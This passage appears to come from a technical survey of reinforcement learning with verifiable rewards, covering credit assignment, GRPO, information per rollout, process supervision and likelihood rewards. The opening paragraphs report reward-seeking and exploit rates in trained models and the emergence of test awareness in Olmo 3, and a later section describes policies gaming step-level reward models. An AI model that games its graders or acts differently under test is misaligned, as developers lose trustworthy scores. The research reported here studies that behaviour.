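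The o3 study is good evidence that reward-seeking grew during that run, but it can't show that checkers caused the growth. There was no matching run with a learned reward model, and a model can seek the approval of either kind of grader. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* offers a somewhat closer comparison. It found exploit rates of 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with rule-based rewards, exploited flaws much more often than DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model. The two also differ in the rest of their later training, so the kind of reward may not be the only cause.

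Olmo 3's published checkpoints let outsiders examine each training stage separately, though so far they have been used to study a related question. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* measured how often the model remarked in its output that it might be in a test. Such remarks were almost absent during pre-training, became more common with supervised fine-tuning, became rare again when the model was trained directly on preferences between pairs of responses, and increased again with RLVR. In the 32-billion-parameter model, about three extra weeks of RLVR roughly doubled them. A model that notices a test isn't necessarily seeking reward, but noticing is part of what it would need to be able to do to seek it.

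## How much can one score teach about thousands of reasoning tokens?

Even a perfect checker gives each rollout only one score. A rollout can run to more than 10,000 tokens, and a few of them may determine whether the answer is right. Credit assignment is the task of finding those tokens.

*Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026) describes RLVR as a decision process, the standard framework of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt and everything the policy has written so far, each action adds a token, and the only reward comes at the end. Training changes the model's parameters in a direction called the policy gradient:

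average over rollouts of A(y) × Σ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens t of rollout y

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of parameter change that raises a token's log-probability fastest. Each token has its own direction, but the same advantage, A(y), multiplies every token's direction in the rollout. If A(y) were always 1 and the text were a reference transcript, the formula would describe supervised fine-tuning.

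In the primes example, that advantage was +1.73 for the two right rollouts and −0.58 for the six wrong ones. If one of the right rollouts included a digression on the history of prime numbers, training would make that digression more likely too. Two of the wrong rollouts correctly excluded 1 but then omitted 2 and answered 75. Training makes the correct step less likely along with the mistake.

Comparing rollouts corrects some of this. Five of the eight left out 1, and their advantages add up to 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about +1.73. The three that counted 1 as a prime add up to −1.73. The group therefore favours leaving out 1, although no one marked that step. The digression appeared only once, so nothing in this group cancels its reward. Because it has no effect on the answer, over many groups it should be about as common in wrong rollouts as in right ones, and its positive and negative advantages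 should roughly cancel.

When each rollout gets a single score, a reasoning habit that helps a little takes more rollouts to detect than one that helps a lot. Suppose half of a policy's rollouts contain a certain habit. If the habit raises the success rate from 50% to 90%, the difference is twice its standard error after about 17 rollouts. If it raises the rate from 50% to 52%, reaching the same threshold takes about 10,000 rollouts, or about 20 training steps of the size DeepSeek-AI used for R1-Zero.

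Some methods estimate which tokens mattered from the policy's own probabilities, for example by giving more weight to tokens it had given low probability. Lafuente-Mercado argues in *ARCA* that these signals can fail under LoRA, which saves memory during training by freezing the original parameters and learning a small set of additional ones. The weights can become nearly uniform, or concentrate on a few positions unrelated to the task.

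### One score per response in RLHF

RLHF also gives one score per response, but credit assignment is usually easier, partly because the responses are shorter. A summary of a Reddit post takes a few dozen tokens, while a chain of thought can be hundreds of times as long.

A reward model also gives graded scores. If all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, a checker scores them all zero, but a reward model would almost certainly rank them. That ranking may not mean much. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, eight scores that differ by hundredths of a point produce advantages as large as eight that differ by whole points, so small errors in the reward model can look like real differences in quality.

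The third difference is how much of the trained text affects the score. When a chatbot replies without a chain of thought, the reward model scores the whole reply, so a pointless sentence can lower the score. The checker for the primes question uses only the two digits of the final answer. RLHF largely loses this advantage with reasoning models, because the reward model may score only the text after the chain of thought, as DeepSeek R1's did.

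### Groups that teach nothing

A checker's score is useful to GRPO only if it varies within a group. If the policy solves a question with probability p, the chance that all G rollouts in a group get the same reward is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Chance of solving the question | All 8 rollouts agree | All 16 agree | All 64 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost never |
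| 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |

Such groups are common. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had the small model Qwen3-1.7B answer each of 37,970 mathematics problems eight times before any training. It got all eight answers right or all eight wrong on 51.4% of the problems.

*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that, without a KL penalty, the update from a group can't be larger than a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards. In the version of GRPO described earlier, the sizes of the eight advantages add up to a maximum of 8 when four rollouts are right, 5.3 when only one is, and 0 when none are. The total drops most sharply between one right rollout and none.

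If the training objective includes a KL penalty, a group without a signal can still change the policy, but only by pulling it towards the reference policy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) confirmed this on 190 problems that a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts.

Groups with no correct rollout may matter more than groups with no incorrect one, because they come from problems the policy has yet to learn to solve. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at many points in training and found that the share of problems without a correct rollout correlated strongly with worse performance (r = −0.86). But weaker policies fail more often anyway, so the correlation doesn't show that these groups hold training back.

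### Choosing prompts the policy can learn from

Developers can remove questions that are too easy or too hard before training. The POLARIS recipe first removes questions that the model solves in all eight attempts, then after each stage of training removes those it solves more than 90% of the time. During each stage, the set of questions doesn't adapt to the policy.

Filtering after generation adapts as the policy changes. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, generates rollouts for more questions than it needs, drops the groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward because they provide no learning signal, and continues until the batch is full. But the policy still has to generate the dropped rollouts, so if half the groups are dropped, filling a batch takes about twice as much generation.

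Predicting which questions will give mixed results takes less compute. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) trains an estimator to do this and generates rollouts only for questions with intermediate predicted success rates. Koyluoglu instead sorted the problems into nine bins by the number of times the untrained model had solved them. During training, the program kept a running estimate of how much the rewards in each bin varied and drew most questions from the bins with the highest estimates. It occasionally drew from the other bins in case the policy had improved on them.

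This removed between 55% and 96% of the groups without a signal, depending on the batch settings. The untrained model solved 37.5% of the test problems. Training with random selection raised that to at most 41.6%, and training with the bins raised it to 42.9%. Sorting the problems once, without updating the estimates, achieved half to two thirds of the bins' extra gain over random selection. DAPO needed 2.1 times as many rollouts as the bins to reach the same accuracy, which is close to what one would expect when half the groups provide no signal.

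The method eliminated most of the wasted groups but gained only 1.3 points, so waste was probably not the main limit on this policy. The training budgets also leave out the initial sorting, which required eight answers to each of 37,970 problems. That is about 304,000 rollouts, more than nine times the largest training budget in the comparison. A developer who reuses the same bins for many runs needs to do this sorting only once.

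Dropping failed questions permanently would be a mistake. In a study of search agents that Koyluoglu cites, about 20% of the questions went from giving no signal to giving one during training. Other methods try to get a signal from groups in which every answer has the same score. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes one that calculates advantages from the policy's uncertainty about each token, although that uncertainty doesn't show which answers are right.

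If the policy never solves a question, changing how questions are chosen doesn't help, but starting with a stronger model does. Raising the success rate on a question from 1% to 10% lowers the chance that all eight attempts in a group get the same score from 92% to 43%. Developers can strengthen the starting model with supervised fine-tuning on transcripts or with mid-training, in which the model continues to predict text, but the text resembles the later tasks. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes raising the initial success rate as one of the main purposes of mid-training.

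### Bits per rollout

Information theory puts a number on how little one verdict can teach. A result with probability p of being right carries, on average,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A right-or-wrong score carries 1 bit of information if the policy solves the question half the time, and 0.08 bits if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. For a rollout of 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token.

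In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford compared this with pre-training. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Much of a text is predictable, so Ord estimated that each token gives a well-trained model about 3 new bits, about 30,000 times as much as a token in a long chain of thought does. Some agent tasks take a million tokens or more, so a pass or fail at the end gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. Ord put the overall reduction at a thousandfold to a millionfold.

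The shortage of information is worst when the policy is weak. Suppose, for simplicity, that an answer is a single token. We can then compare a verdict on the policy's guess with seeing the right token, which carries −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the policy gives that token.

| Chance of the right answer | A verdict on one guess | Seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 10 bits |
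| 1% | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 95% | 0.29 bits | 0.07 bits |

If each tenfold improvement takes about the same amount of computation, a model that starts out succeeding once in 100,000 attempts spends most of its training while each verdict provides less than a tenth of a bit of information. Verdicts become competitive only once the model succeeds fairly often.

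A score can carry more information if it gives partial credit. A program tested on ten unit tests can pass any number from 0 to 10, and those eleven possible scores can carry up to about 3.5 bits. Ord mentions a reward stored as a 32-bit number, which could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

### Few bits, but about the task

Reinforcement learning has achieved more than these figures would suggest. R1-Zero's training included about 5.3 million rollouts, so the verdicts on its answers carried at most 5.3 million bits, or 0.67 megabytes. Yet its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose about fivefold.

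Part of the explanation is that some bits are more useful than others. The model learns from a transcript for the primes question whether its author wrote "first" or "to begin with", whether the primes were in a list, and where the commas went. Most of this has no bearing on whether the answer is 77, which is all the verdict covers. Ord acknowledged this in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, giving the example of a hastily written discussion board comment, whose exact wording is worth very little.

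The blog post on inefficiency goes further and treats the extra bits as noise that can obscure what matters for the task. Its main evidence is that fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts works less well than policy gradients, even though the text is the same and every token has a loss. If information per token were decisive, fine-tuning should work much better. The post gives no measurements and calls its argument speculative. The comparison is also confounded, because fine-tuning on successes discards the incorrect rollouts, which policy gradients use to make mistakes less likely.

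The policy writes the rollouts itself, so a verdict only has to help select the reasoning, not supply it. Picking the best of 1,000 approaches that the policy already uses takes about 10 bits, while specifying one unfamiliar approach in 500 tokens takes about 1,500 bits at Ord's 3 bits per token. Reinforcement learning can therefore work with very little information if the policy already sometimes uses a good approach, but it is a poor way to learn a language from scratch.

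In *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines tested how much a model needs to store. It trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 rollouts each. At one bit per rollout, the verdicts carried at most 320,000 bits. The smallest possible LoRA adapter for this model, with 3 million parameters, reached the same accuracy as training all 8 billion. In supervised training on large datasets, small adapters eventually fell behind, apparently because they ran out of capacity.

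This fits the claim that verdicts carry little information, but also shows that they carry enough for a substantial improvement. It doesn't show that the model learned a full bit from each verdict. An upper limit on what a model could learn is weak evidence of how much it did learn, and this also applies to pre-training, where the limit is much higher.

Ord guessed that reinforcement learning produces narrower gains because it provides so little information. Pre-training covers subjects as varied as fashion advice and Ming dynasty politics, so a model that improved on one test used to improve on many others. Reinforcement learning greatly improves a model on the tasks its developers chose, and Ord expected it to produce fewer abilities they hadn't planned.

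In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord later read the slopes off OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. The same improvement took 100 times as much computation when the model was answering questions, but 10,000 times as much in reinforcement learning. Ord linked this to the shortage of information and concluded, in November 2025, that more reinforcement learning would soon stop producing gains for little computation.

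Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the slopes came from a few points on charts whose axes mostly had no numbers. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one study at a much smaller scale, an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. This second objection is serious because the number of bits in a verdict stays the same when the algorithm improves. If the slope can double anyway, information per rollout didn't limit the weaker method.

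### Scoring each step

An obvious response to the shortage is process supervision, which judges every step of the reasoning, instead of outcome supervision, which judges only the final result. Researchers working on reward models made the early comparisons of the two in 2022 and 2023.

Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared process and outcome supervision on school word problems and found similar accuracy on the final answers, but process supervision reduced the number of solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human feedback.

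People marked each step of a model's solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, producing PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Labelling stopped at the first mistake, so process and outcome supervision gave the same information about a correct solution. For an incorrect one, process supervision also showed where the first mistake was, which provides at most 4.3 more bits of information in a 20-step solution.

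A reward model trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct, and the solution's score was the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 99% each give a score of 0.90. If one of them falls to 20%, the score drops to 0.18.

The team then had a model write many solutions to each problem and used the reward models to choose among them. The reward model trained with process supervision chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per problem, process supervision scored 72.9%, outcome supervision 63.8%, and taking the most common answer 61.3%. The two main reward models had learned from different data, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment where both methods used the same training solutions.

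These results concern choosing among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately didn't use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so it couldn't adapt to the reward model's mistakes.

When a policy does have that opportunity, learned step scores often fail. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, 43% of the reward a policy had gained from a process reward model disappeared when the researchers rephrased its responses, which means much of the gain had come from wording. In another, using such a model as the reward cut a policy's accuracy on school word problems from 71.1% to 31.2%.

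The reasons are partly the same as for any learned reward model, including errors in the labels. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong. Scoring each step also gives the policy more chances to exploit a scoring error, and the policy can raise its score by changing how it divides its reasoning into steps.

Suppose every step scores 0.95. If the reward is the sum of the scores, five necessary steps earn 4.75 and thirty trivial ones earn 28.5, so the policy does better by adding trivial steps. If the reward is the product, five steps earn 0.77 and two earn 0.90, so the policy does better by fitting its work into fewer steps. Step scores also evaluate only the written steps, which aren't always the ones that produced the answer.

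The team whose policy had fallen to 31.2% found a safer way to use the step scores. It used them only when every rollout in a group was wrong, and the hacking didn't appear. The checker still determined the rewards for all other groups, while the step scores provided a training signal for groups that would otherwise have had none.

### Step scores from the verdict

Developers can also derive step scores from the checker. They stop a rollout after a given step, let the policy finish it several times, and measure the fraction of continuations that are right. A step's advantage is the change in that fraction from before the step to after it.

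Suppose the policy solves the primes question 25% of the time. In one rollout it lists the eight primes correctly, and from there it would succeed 80% of the time. It then adds them incorrectly, a mistake it would notice only 5% of the time, and ends with a wrong answer.

| Step | Success rate before | Success rate after | Step's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the primes correctly | 25% | 80% | +0.55 |
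| Adds two of them wrongly | 80% | 5% | −0.75 |
| Finishes the sum | 5% | 0% | −0.05 |

The three advantages add up to −0.25. That is exactly the advantage every token would get from the verdict alone, without dividing by the standard deviation. The additional rollouts have distributed the same verdict among the steps, and the good step now has a positive score. This takes a lot of computation. Eight continuations from each of 20 steps would mean 160 partial rollouts to analyse a single one. (A stronger model can instead score every token by how likely it would have been to write it, which needs no continuations.)

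*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proved that the advantages of any policy can serve as step rewards in this way without changing which policy is best. Using the success rates themselves as rewards can lead to a worse policy. In the table, a policy rewarded with 0.80 for each step taken after listing the primes could get more total reward by adding steps at that point than by finishing the sum.

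### What the theory says about outcome supervision

Jia and colleagues also asked whether learning from outcomes needs fundamentally more data than learning from step scores. They considered a fixed dataset in which each attempt has one total score, the sum of unknown scores for its steps. Their method finds step scores whose sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible, then trains a policy as if those scores had been in the data.

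How well this works depends on coverage, meaning how much of what a good policy would do already appears in the data. We can measure coverage over whole attempts or single steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, the data come from random choices, and the best policy always takes the first option. At each step, the first option is only twice as common under that policy as in the data, but the full sequence of 20 first options is 2²⁰ (about a million) times as common.

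Researchers had generally assumed that outcome supervision depends on the larger number. Jia and colleagues proved that the smaller one is enough. As a result, outcome supervision needs no more data than process supervision, apart from factors that grow as a power of the number of steps. They concluded that any performance gap between the two in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

The result is less reassuring for language models because their state is all the text written so far. The last state therefore identifies the whole rollout, which makes the two measures of coverage equal. The theorem still holds, but it loses its main advantage unless different texts can count as the same state. It also includes a factor that is a power of the number of steps, which is large when each step is a token.

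*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that learning from total scores takes on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts, where H is the number of steps and ε is the permitted error. The known lower limit for learning from step scores is H³/ε². Outcome supervision therefore adds a factor of H to the number of attempts, which is 20 for a 20-step solution and 10,000 for a 10,000-token rollout if every token counts as a step. No algorithm can avoid this extra factor in the worst case, even in a task where each step offers only two choices and their results are deterministic.

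Those results concern fixed datasets, whereas RLVR generates new rollouts as the policy changes. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, found that the two kinds of supervision are nearly equivalent in that setting too if a suitable measure of coverage is small. They also constructed a task with only two steps, whose rewards are determined by a formula with d unknown numbers. An algorithm needs roughly d²/ε² attempts if it receives a score for each step, but the number grows exponentially in d if it receives only the total.

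Since this task has only two steps, the length of the reasoning can't be the cause of the difficulty. A learner given only the total score can't detect the simple structure that separate scores would reveal, so it has to search for a rare combination by trial and error. Chen and colleagues' near-equivalence doesn't apply, because in a task this hard the coverage number must itself be exponentially large.

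Ren and Xie give the exponential case closest to a mathematics problem. They replaced the sum of the step scores with their product, so that an attempt scores 1 only if every step succeeds. A fixed dataset may then have to contain on the order of 2^H attempts before any method can learn a good policy. This is like a lock with 20 switches where the only feedback is whether the lock opens. A random attempt succeeds about once in a million, and a failure gives almost no clue about which switches are wrong. If each switch had a light showing whether it was set correctly, one attempt would be enough to find the right setting.

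A reasoning model already has some skill at each step, and that skill affects how often it can learn from the final score. If a problem takes 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves about one problem in a million. Practically every group of eight rollouts then contains only wrong answers, so the model learns nothing from it. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it solves 12% of the problems, and about two groups in three contain both right and wrong answers.

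## Can closeness to a reference stand in for a checker?

When every rollout in a group is wrong, a checker gives the policy nothing to learn from. But a policy that never answers 77 to the primes question still gives 77 some probability, and that probability is higher after a chain of thought that lists most of the primes correctly than after one that goes wrong at the start. A likelihood reward scores the reasoning by this probability or its logarithm. It requires a reference answer, but no check of whether the policy's own answer matches it.

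### The average over hidden reasoning

A reasoning model can reach the same answer through many chains of thought. If x is the prompt, z is a chain of thought and a* is the reference answer, the overall probability of the reference answer is

π(a* | x) = average of π(a* | x, z) over the chains z that the policy writes for x

Suppose the policy lists the primes correctly in 25% of its chains of thought and then gives 77 a probability of 0.95. In the other 75% it makes a mistake and gives 77 a probability of 0.01. The average probability is 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.01, or 0.245. A real model has too many possible chains of thought to calculate this average exactly, so the training program samples a few. It stops each one just before the answer, inserts the reference answer, and computes that answer's probability in a single pass through the model.

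The simplest reward is that probability itself, π(a* | x, z). Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced this method, called VeriFree, in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. If only one string counts as correct, the reward equals the average score from an exact-match checker. When the policy gives 77 a probability of 0.6 after some chain of thought, a checker would return 1 in 60% of attempts and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree returns 0.6 every time. The team proved that removing this randomness never makes the gradient estimate noisier and usually reduces the noise.

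*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the average of the answer's token probabilities instead of their product. Suppose two chains of thought give the three tokens of an answer probabilities of (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9). The products are 0.0063 and 0.0315, a fivefold difference that comes from one unlikely token, perhaps a synonym. The averages are 0.537 and 0.550. RLPR then subtracts the score the answer gets without any reasoning, so that an easily guessed answer doesn't earn a high reward, and sets any negative result to zero.

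The log-probability reward, log π(a* | x, z), is the same quantity that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning maximise. But by Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average. In the primes example, the average log-probability is 0.25 × log 0.95 + 0.75 × log 0.01, or about −3.5, while log 0.245 is about −1.4. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) narrows this gap with JEPO, which averages the probabilities within a group of rollouts before taking the logarithm.

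### A 200-token answer

These choices matter little for a short answer like 77 but a great deal for a long one. For example, the policy might give every token of a 200-token reference answer a probability of 0.90 after one chain of thought and 0.92 after another.

| Reward | Tokens at 0.90 | Tokens at 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability (VeriFree) | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Average token probability (RLPR, before subtraction) | 0.90 | 0.92 |
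| Log-probability | −21.1 | −16.7 |

Both probabilities are too close to zero to be useful as rewards. The log-probabilities differ by 4.4, which is a clear signal that the second chain of thought was better. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, could magnify the tiny probabilities, but then the best rollout in each group would get nearly all the credit.

JEPO scores the group as a whole, here −17.4, and credits each chain of thought with that score minus the score the group would get without it. The better chain gets +3.7 and the worse one −0.7. The same kind of comparison using plain log-probabilities would give them +4.4 and −4.4. JEPO therefore penalizes a poor chain less when another chain in the group did well.

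### Reinforcing the reasoning and imitating the answer

The policy affects a likelihood reward in two ways: it writes the chain of thought, and it assigns the probability to the answer. The gradient therefore has two parts. For the log-probability reward it is

average over z of [ log π(a* | x, z) × ∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(a* | x, z) ]

The reasoning part, on the left of the plus sign, is an ordinary policy gradient. It makes a chain of thought more probable if the reference answer was likely to follow it. In practice, the program first subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group from each rollout's reward. The imitation part, on the right, is supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer, with the policy's own reasoning placed before it. Without a chain of thought, only supervised fine-tuning is left.

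VeriFree has the same two parts but multiplies the imitation part by the probability of the answer. To explain why, Zhou and colleagues use the example of a chain of thought that ends in "a total of 7 apples" when the correct answer is 6. The log-probability method trains the policy at full weight to write 6 after this reasoning, which could teach it to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning. If the policy gives 6 a probability of 0.02 after this reasoning, VeriFree applies only 2% of that weight.

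How much imitation helps seems to depend on the length of the answer. Tang and colleagues varied the weight on the imitation part and found that weights between 0 and 0.01 worked best for short mathematical answers, because larger weights led the policy to memorise the training answers. For long proofs, a weight of about 1 worked better, and training without the imitation part stalled at a worse level. The policy's chains of thought for proofs tended to be outlines, so it still had to learn to write the proof itself.

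### Results on short answers

Zhou and colleagues used VeriFree to train three sizes of Qwen3 on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with answers of fewer than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, the largest model rose from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when it was trained with a language model as the checker. For the smallest model, the two methods were practically equal, at 46.9% and 47.0%. VeriFree also needed less memory because it didn't run a second model.

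Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions outside mathematics and didn't limit the length of the answers. With RLPR, the model averaged 53.6% over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% with a rule-based checker and 52.0% with a recipe that used a trained checker model. The gain over rules was larger for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 42.3% with RLPR and 38.5% with the rule-based checker. Rules handle the kind of questions used in training badly. When people labelled responses to 50 such questions, the rule-based checker scored 0.61 at ranking right answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.95 on 50 mathematics questions.

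The team then replaced the average token probability with the likelihood of the whole answer. The model's score on TheoremQA, a set of university-level science problems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%. This doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues' results, because their seven-token limit had removed the answers for which multiplying probabilities fails.

Yu and colleagues also argued that likelihood can improve on a reliable checker, because it gives partial credit. If the reference answer is 200, they consider 199 better than 1. In a counting problem both are wrong, but a chain of thought that ends at 199 has probably done more of the work correctly, which is worth reinforcing. Adding RLPR's reward to a rule-based one for mathematics questions raised the TheoremQA score from 44.8% to 48.8% but lowered the score on Minerva, another set of science and mathematics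 problems, from 50.0% to 49.0%.

### Short and long answers compared

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic comparison of these rewards in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They used four datasets to train two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, that had already been trained to follow instructions. MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000) have short answers that a program can check. NuminaProof, which contains theorems with written proofs, and Alpaca, which contains general requests with example replies, have long answers and about 50,000 examples each.

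The team compared likelihood rewards with two baselines: reinforcement learning with a checker that accepted only exact matches, and supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers without any chain of thought. The table shows the share of short-answer problems each model solved when it always chose its most likely next token, averaged over two runs.

| Problems solved | Before training | Exact-match checker | Probability | Average token probability | Log-probability | Supervised fine-tuning |
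|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 17.1% | 42.7% | 44.2% | 44.0% | 43.3% | 14.4% |
| Qwen, MATH | 21.2% | 55.9% | 56.5% | 57.4% | 56.8% | 18.3% |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 10.1% | 28.6% | 31.8% | 30.8% | 32.4% | 9.9% |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 14.0% | 38.3% | 38.7% | 39.2% | 37.9% | 11.5% |

On these problems, likelihood rewards did about as well as the checker or slightly better. The supervised models did much worse because they had to answer without reasoning. Some of the likelihood rewards' advantage over the checker may come from the scoring. The test, like the checker, required an exact match, and the imitation part teaches the policy to write answers in the reference's form. A checker that recognised equivalent answers might have closed the gap.

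The ranking changes if the models draw each token at random according to its probability, as they do during training. Qwen then solved 44.2% of the MATH problems after training with log-probabilities, compared with 55.4% after training with the checker. The log-probability reward severely penalises a policy for giving the reference answer almost no chance. If the answer's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the reward drops by 4.6, compared with only 0.0099 when the reward is the probability itself. Policies trained on log-probabilities therefore spread probability over several plausible answers, and random sampling sometimes picks a wrong one.

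Spreading probability across several possible answers lowers perplexity, which is higher when the model gives the reference answer less probability. A perplexity of 2 means that the answer's tokens have a typical probability of one half. For Qwen on MATH, perplexity was 1.55 after training with log-probabilities, 1.99 after supervised fine-tuning and 8.25 after training with the checker. A developer who wants a single correct answer may not care about this, but it matters if the model's probabilities are supposed to show how likely its answers are to be correct.

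On the long answers there was no checker, so the team measured only perplexity.

| Perplexity of the reference answer | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Log-probability | Probability | Tokens of reasoning before and after log-probability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 3.62 | 474 → 9 |
| Qwen, proofs | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 3.27 | 226 → 5 |
| Llama, general requests | 3.85 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 4.84 | 134 → 14 |
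| Qwen, general requests | 4.04 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 3.66 | 84 → 17 |

Probability rewards achieved nothing on the proofs, as the 200-token example suggests. Log-probability rewards matched supervised fine-tuning almost exactly, because the policy had stopped reasoning. The token counts include about five tokens of formatting, so Qwen's chain of thought for proofs had vanished. Without a chain of thought, only the imitation part of the gradient is left, and the method becomes a form of supervised fine-tuning that uses more compute. On the short-answer problems, the chains of thought also shrank at first but later grew back.

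### Why the reasoning disappeared

Kwiatkowski and colleagues looked for the cause by sampling 1,000 chains of thought for each of 100 problems. Within a problem, the reference answer tended to have a higher log-probability after a shorter chain, so training initially pushed the policy towards shorter chains. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty for short reasoning kept the chains long but made the reference answers less likely. Before reinforcement learning, the team also tried fine-tuning the model to write proofs after its own chains of thought. The reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the model still did no better than with supervised fine-tuning.

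The team suggests that long reasoning may take longer to train, or that a model writing a long answer can do much of the necessary reasoning as it writes. The way the reward is computed may also contribute. When the program calculates the probability of the 150th token of a proof, the policy has already seen the reference's first 149 tokens. Those tokens reveal most of the argument, so a chain of thought can add little, whereas a short answer like 77 has no preceding argument to help predict it.

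*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a variant called NOVER whose formula might counteract the shrinking. NOVER ranks the rollouts in a group by the perplexity of the reference answer, after an adjustment that favours longer chains of thought. But rewarding length doesn't necessarily produce useful reasoning, as the experiments that penalized short reasoning showed.

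Tang and colleagues did get better results than supervised fine-tuning on proofs. They used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and, according to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, trained them about ten times as long, with larger batches. So reasoning may eventually help with proofs, but only with much more training than short answers need. But both teams measured success by the likelihood of the reference proofs, which a policy can raise by learning mathematicians' phrasing. Neither team tested whether the models' own proofs were correct.

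### Right answers in other words

A likelihood reward gives no credit for a correct answer that differs from the reference. Suppose the reference is π/4. After one chain of thought, the policy gives "45°" a probability of 0.8 and "π/4" a probability of 0.1, so it would be right 90% of the time. After another, it gives "π/4" a probability of 0.3 and otherwise writes something wrong. The good reasoning gets a reward of 0.1, while the bad reasoning gets 0.3. Answer-matching rules also reject 45°, but developers can add a rule for angles. To fix a likelihood reward, they would have to add up the probabilities of all acceptable answers, and Tang and colleagues point out that listing them all is difficult or impossible.

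For short answers, the harm from using a single reference appears to be small. Zhou and colleagues collected equivalent correct answers for about 12,000 mathematics problems, and a model trained with these as additional references did only slightly better than one trained with a single reference per problem. The model can learn from the imitation part of training that, for example, the dataset writes angles in radians, and it then writes its correct answers in the same form as the references.

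A long answer has so many good versions that the policy can't predict which one the dataset contains. Tang and colleagues saw a sign of this on a set of mathematics problems with partly uncheckable answers. Training with a checker made the model more accurate but didn't make the reference answers more likely. The model was apparently writing correct answers in forms that differed from the references, so measuring the references' likelihood missed the improvement.

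In *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026) try to give credit for answers equivalent to the reference. They let the policy finish its own answer, then set the reward to the probability that the policy would produce the reference answer given the one it just wrote. A model that has learned that 45° equals π/4 should give π/4 a high probability after writing 45°. This makes the policy a kind of judge, so the reward's accuracy depends on how well the policy can recognize equivalent answers.

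### Word overlap and embeddings

Developers can also compare a finished response with the reference. Training on word overlap made Su and colleagues' model slightly worse at mathematics, but it has worked better for general requests. *BLEUBERI* (2025) used BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences in a response also appear in a reference, as the reward in GRPO. On creative tasks, where a single reference seems least suitable, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7 after this training, 67.2 after training with a reward model and 60.4 after supervised fine-tuning. Random rewards brought no meaningful gains on general requests, so the gains from BLEU probably weren't an artefact like those on MATH-500.

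Word overlap is a better measure of quality for general requests than for mathematics. For example, two explanations of opportunity cost that share many phrases are likely to cover the same points, so overlap with a good explanation is some evidence of quality.

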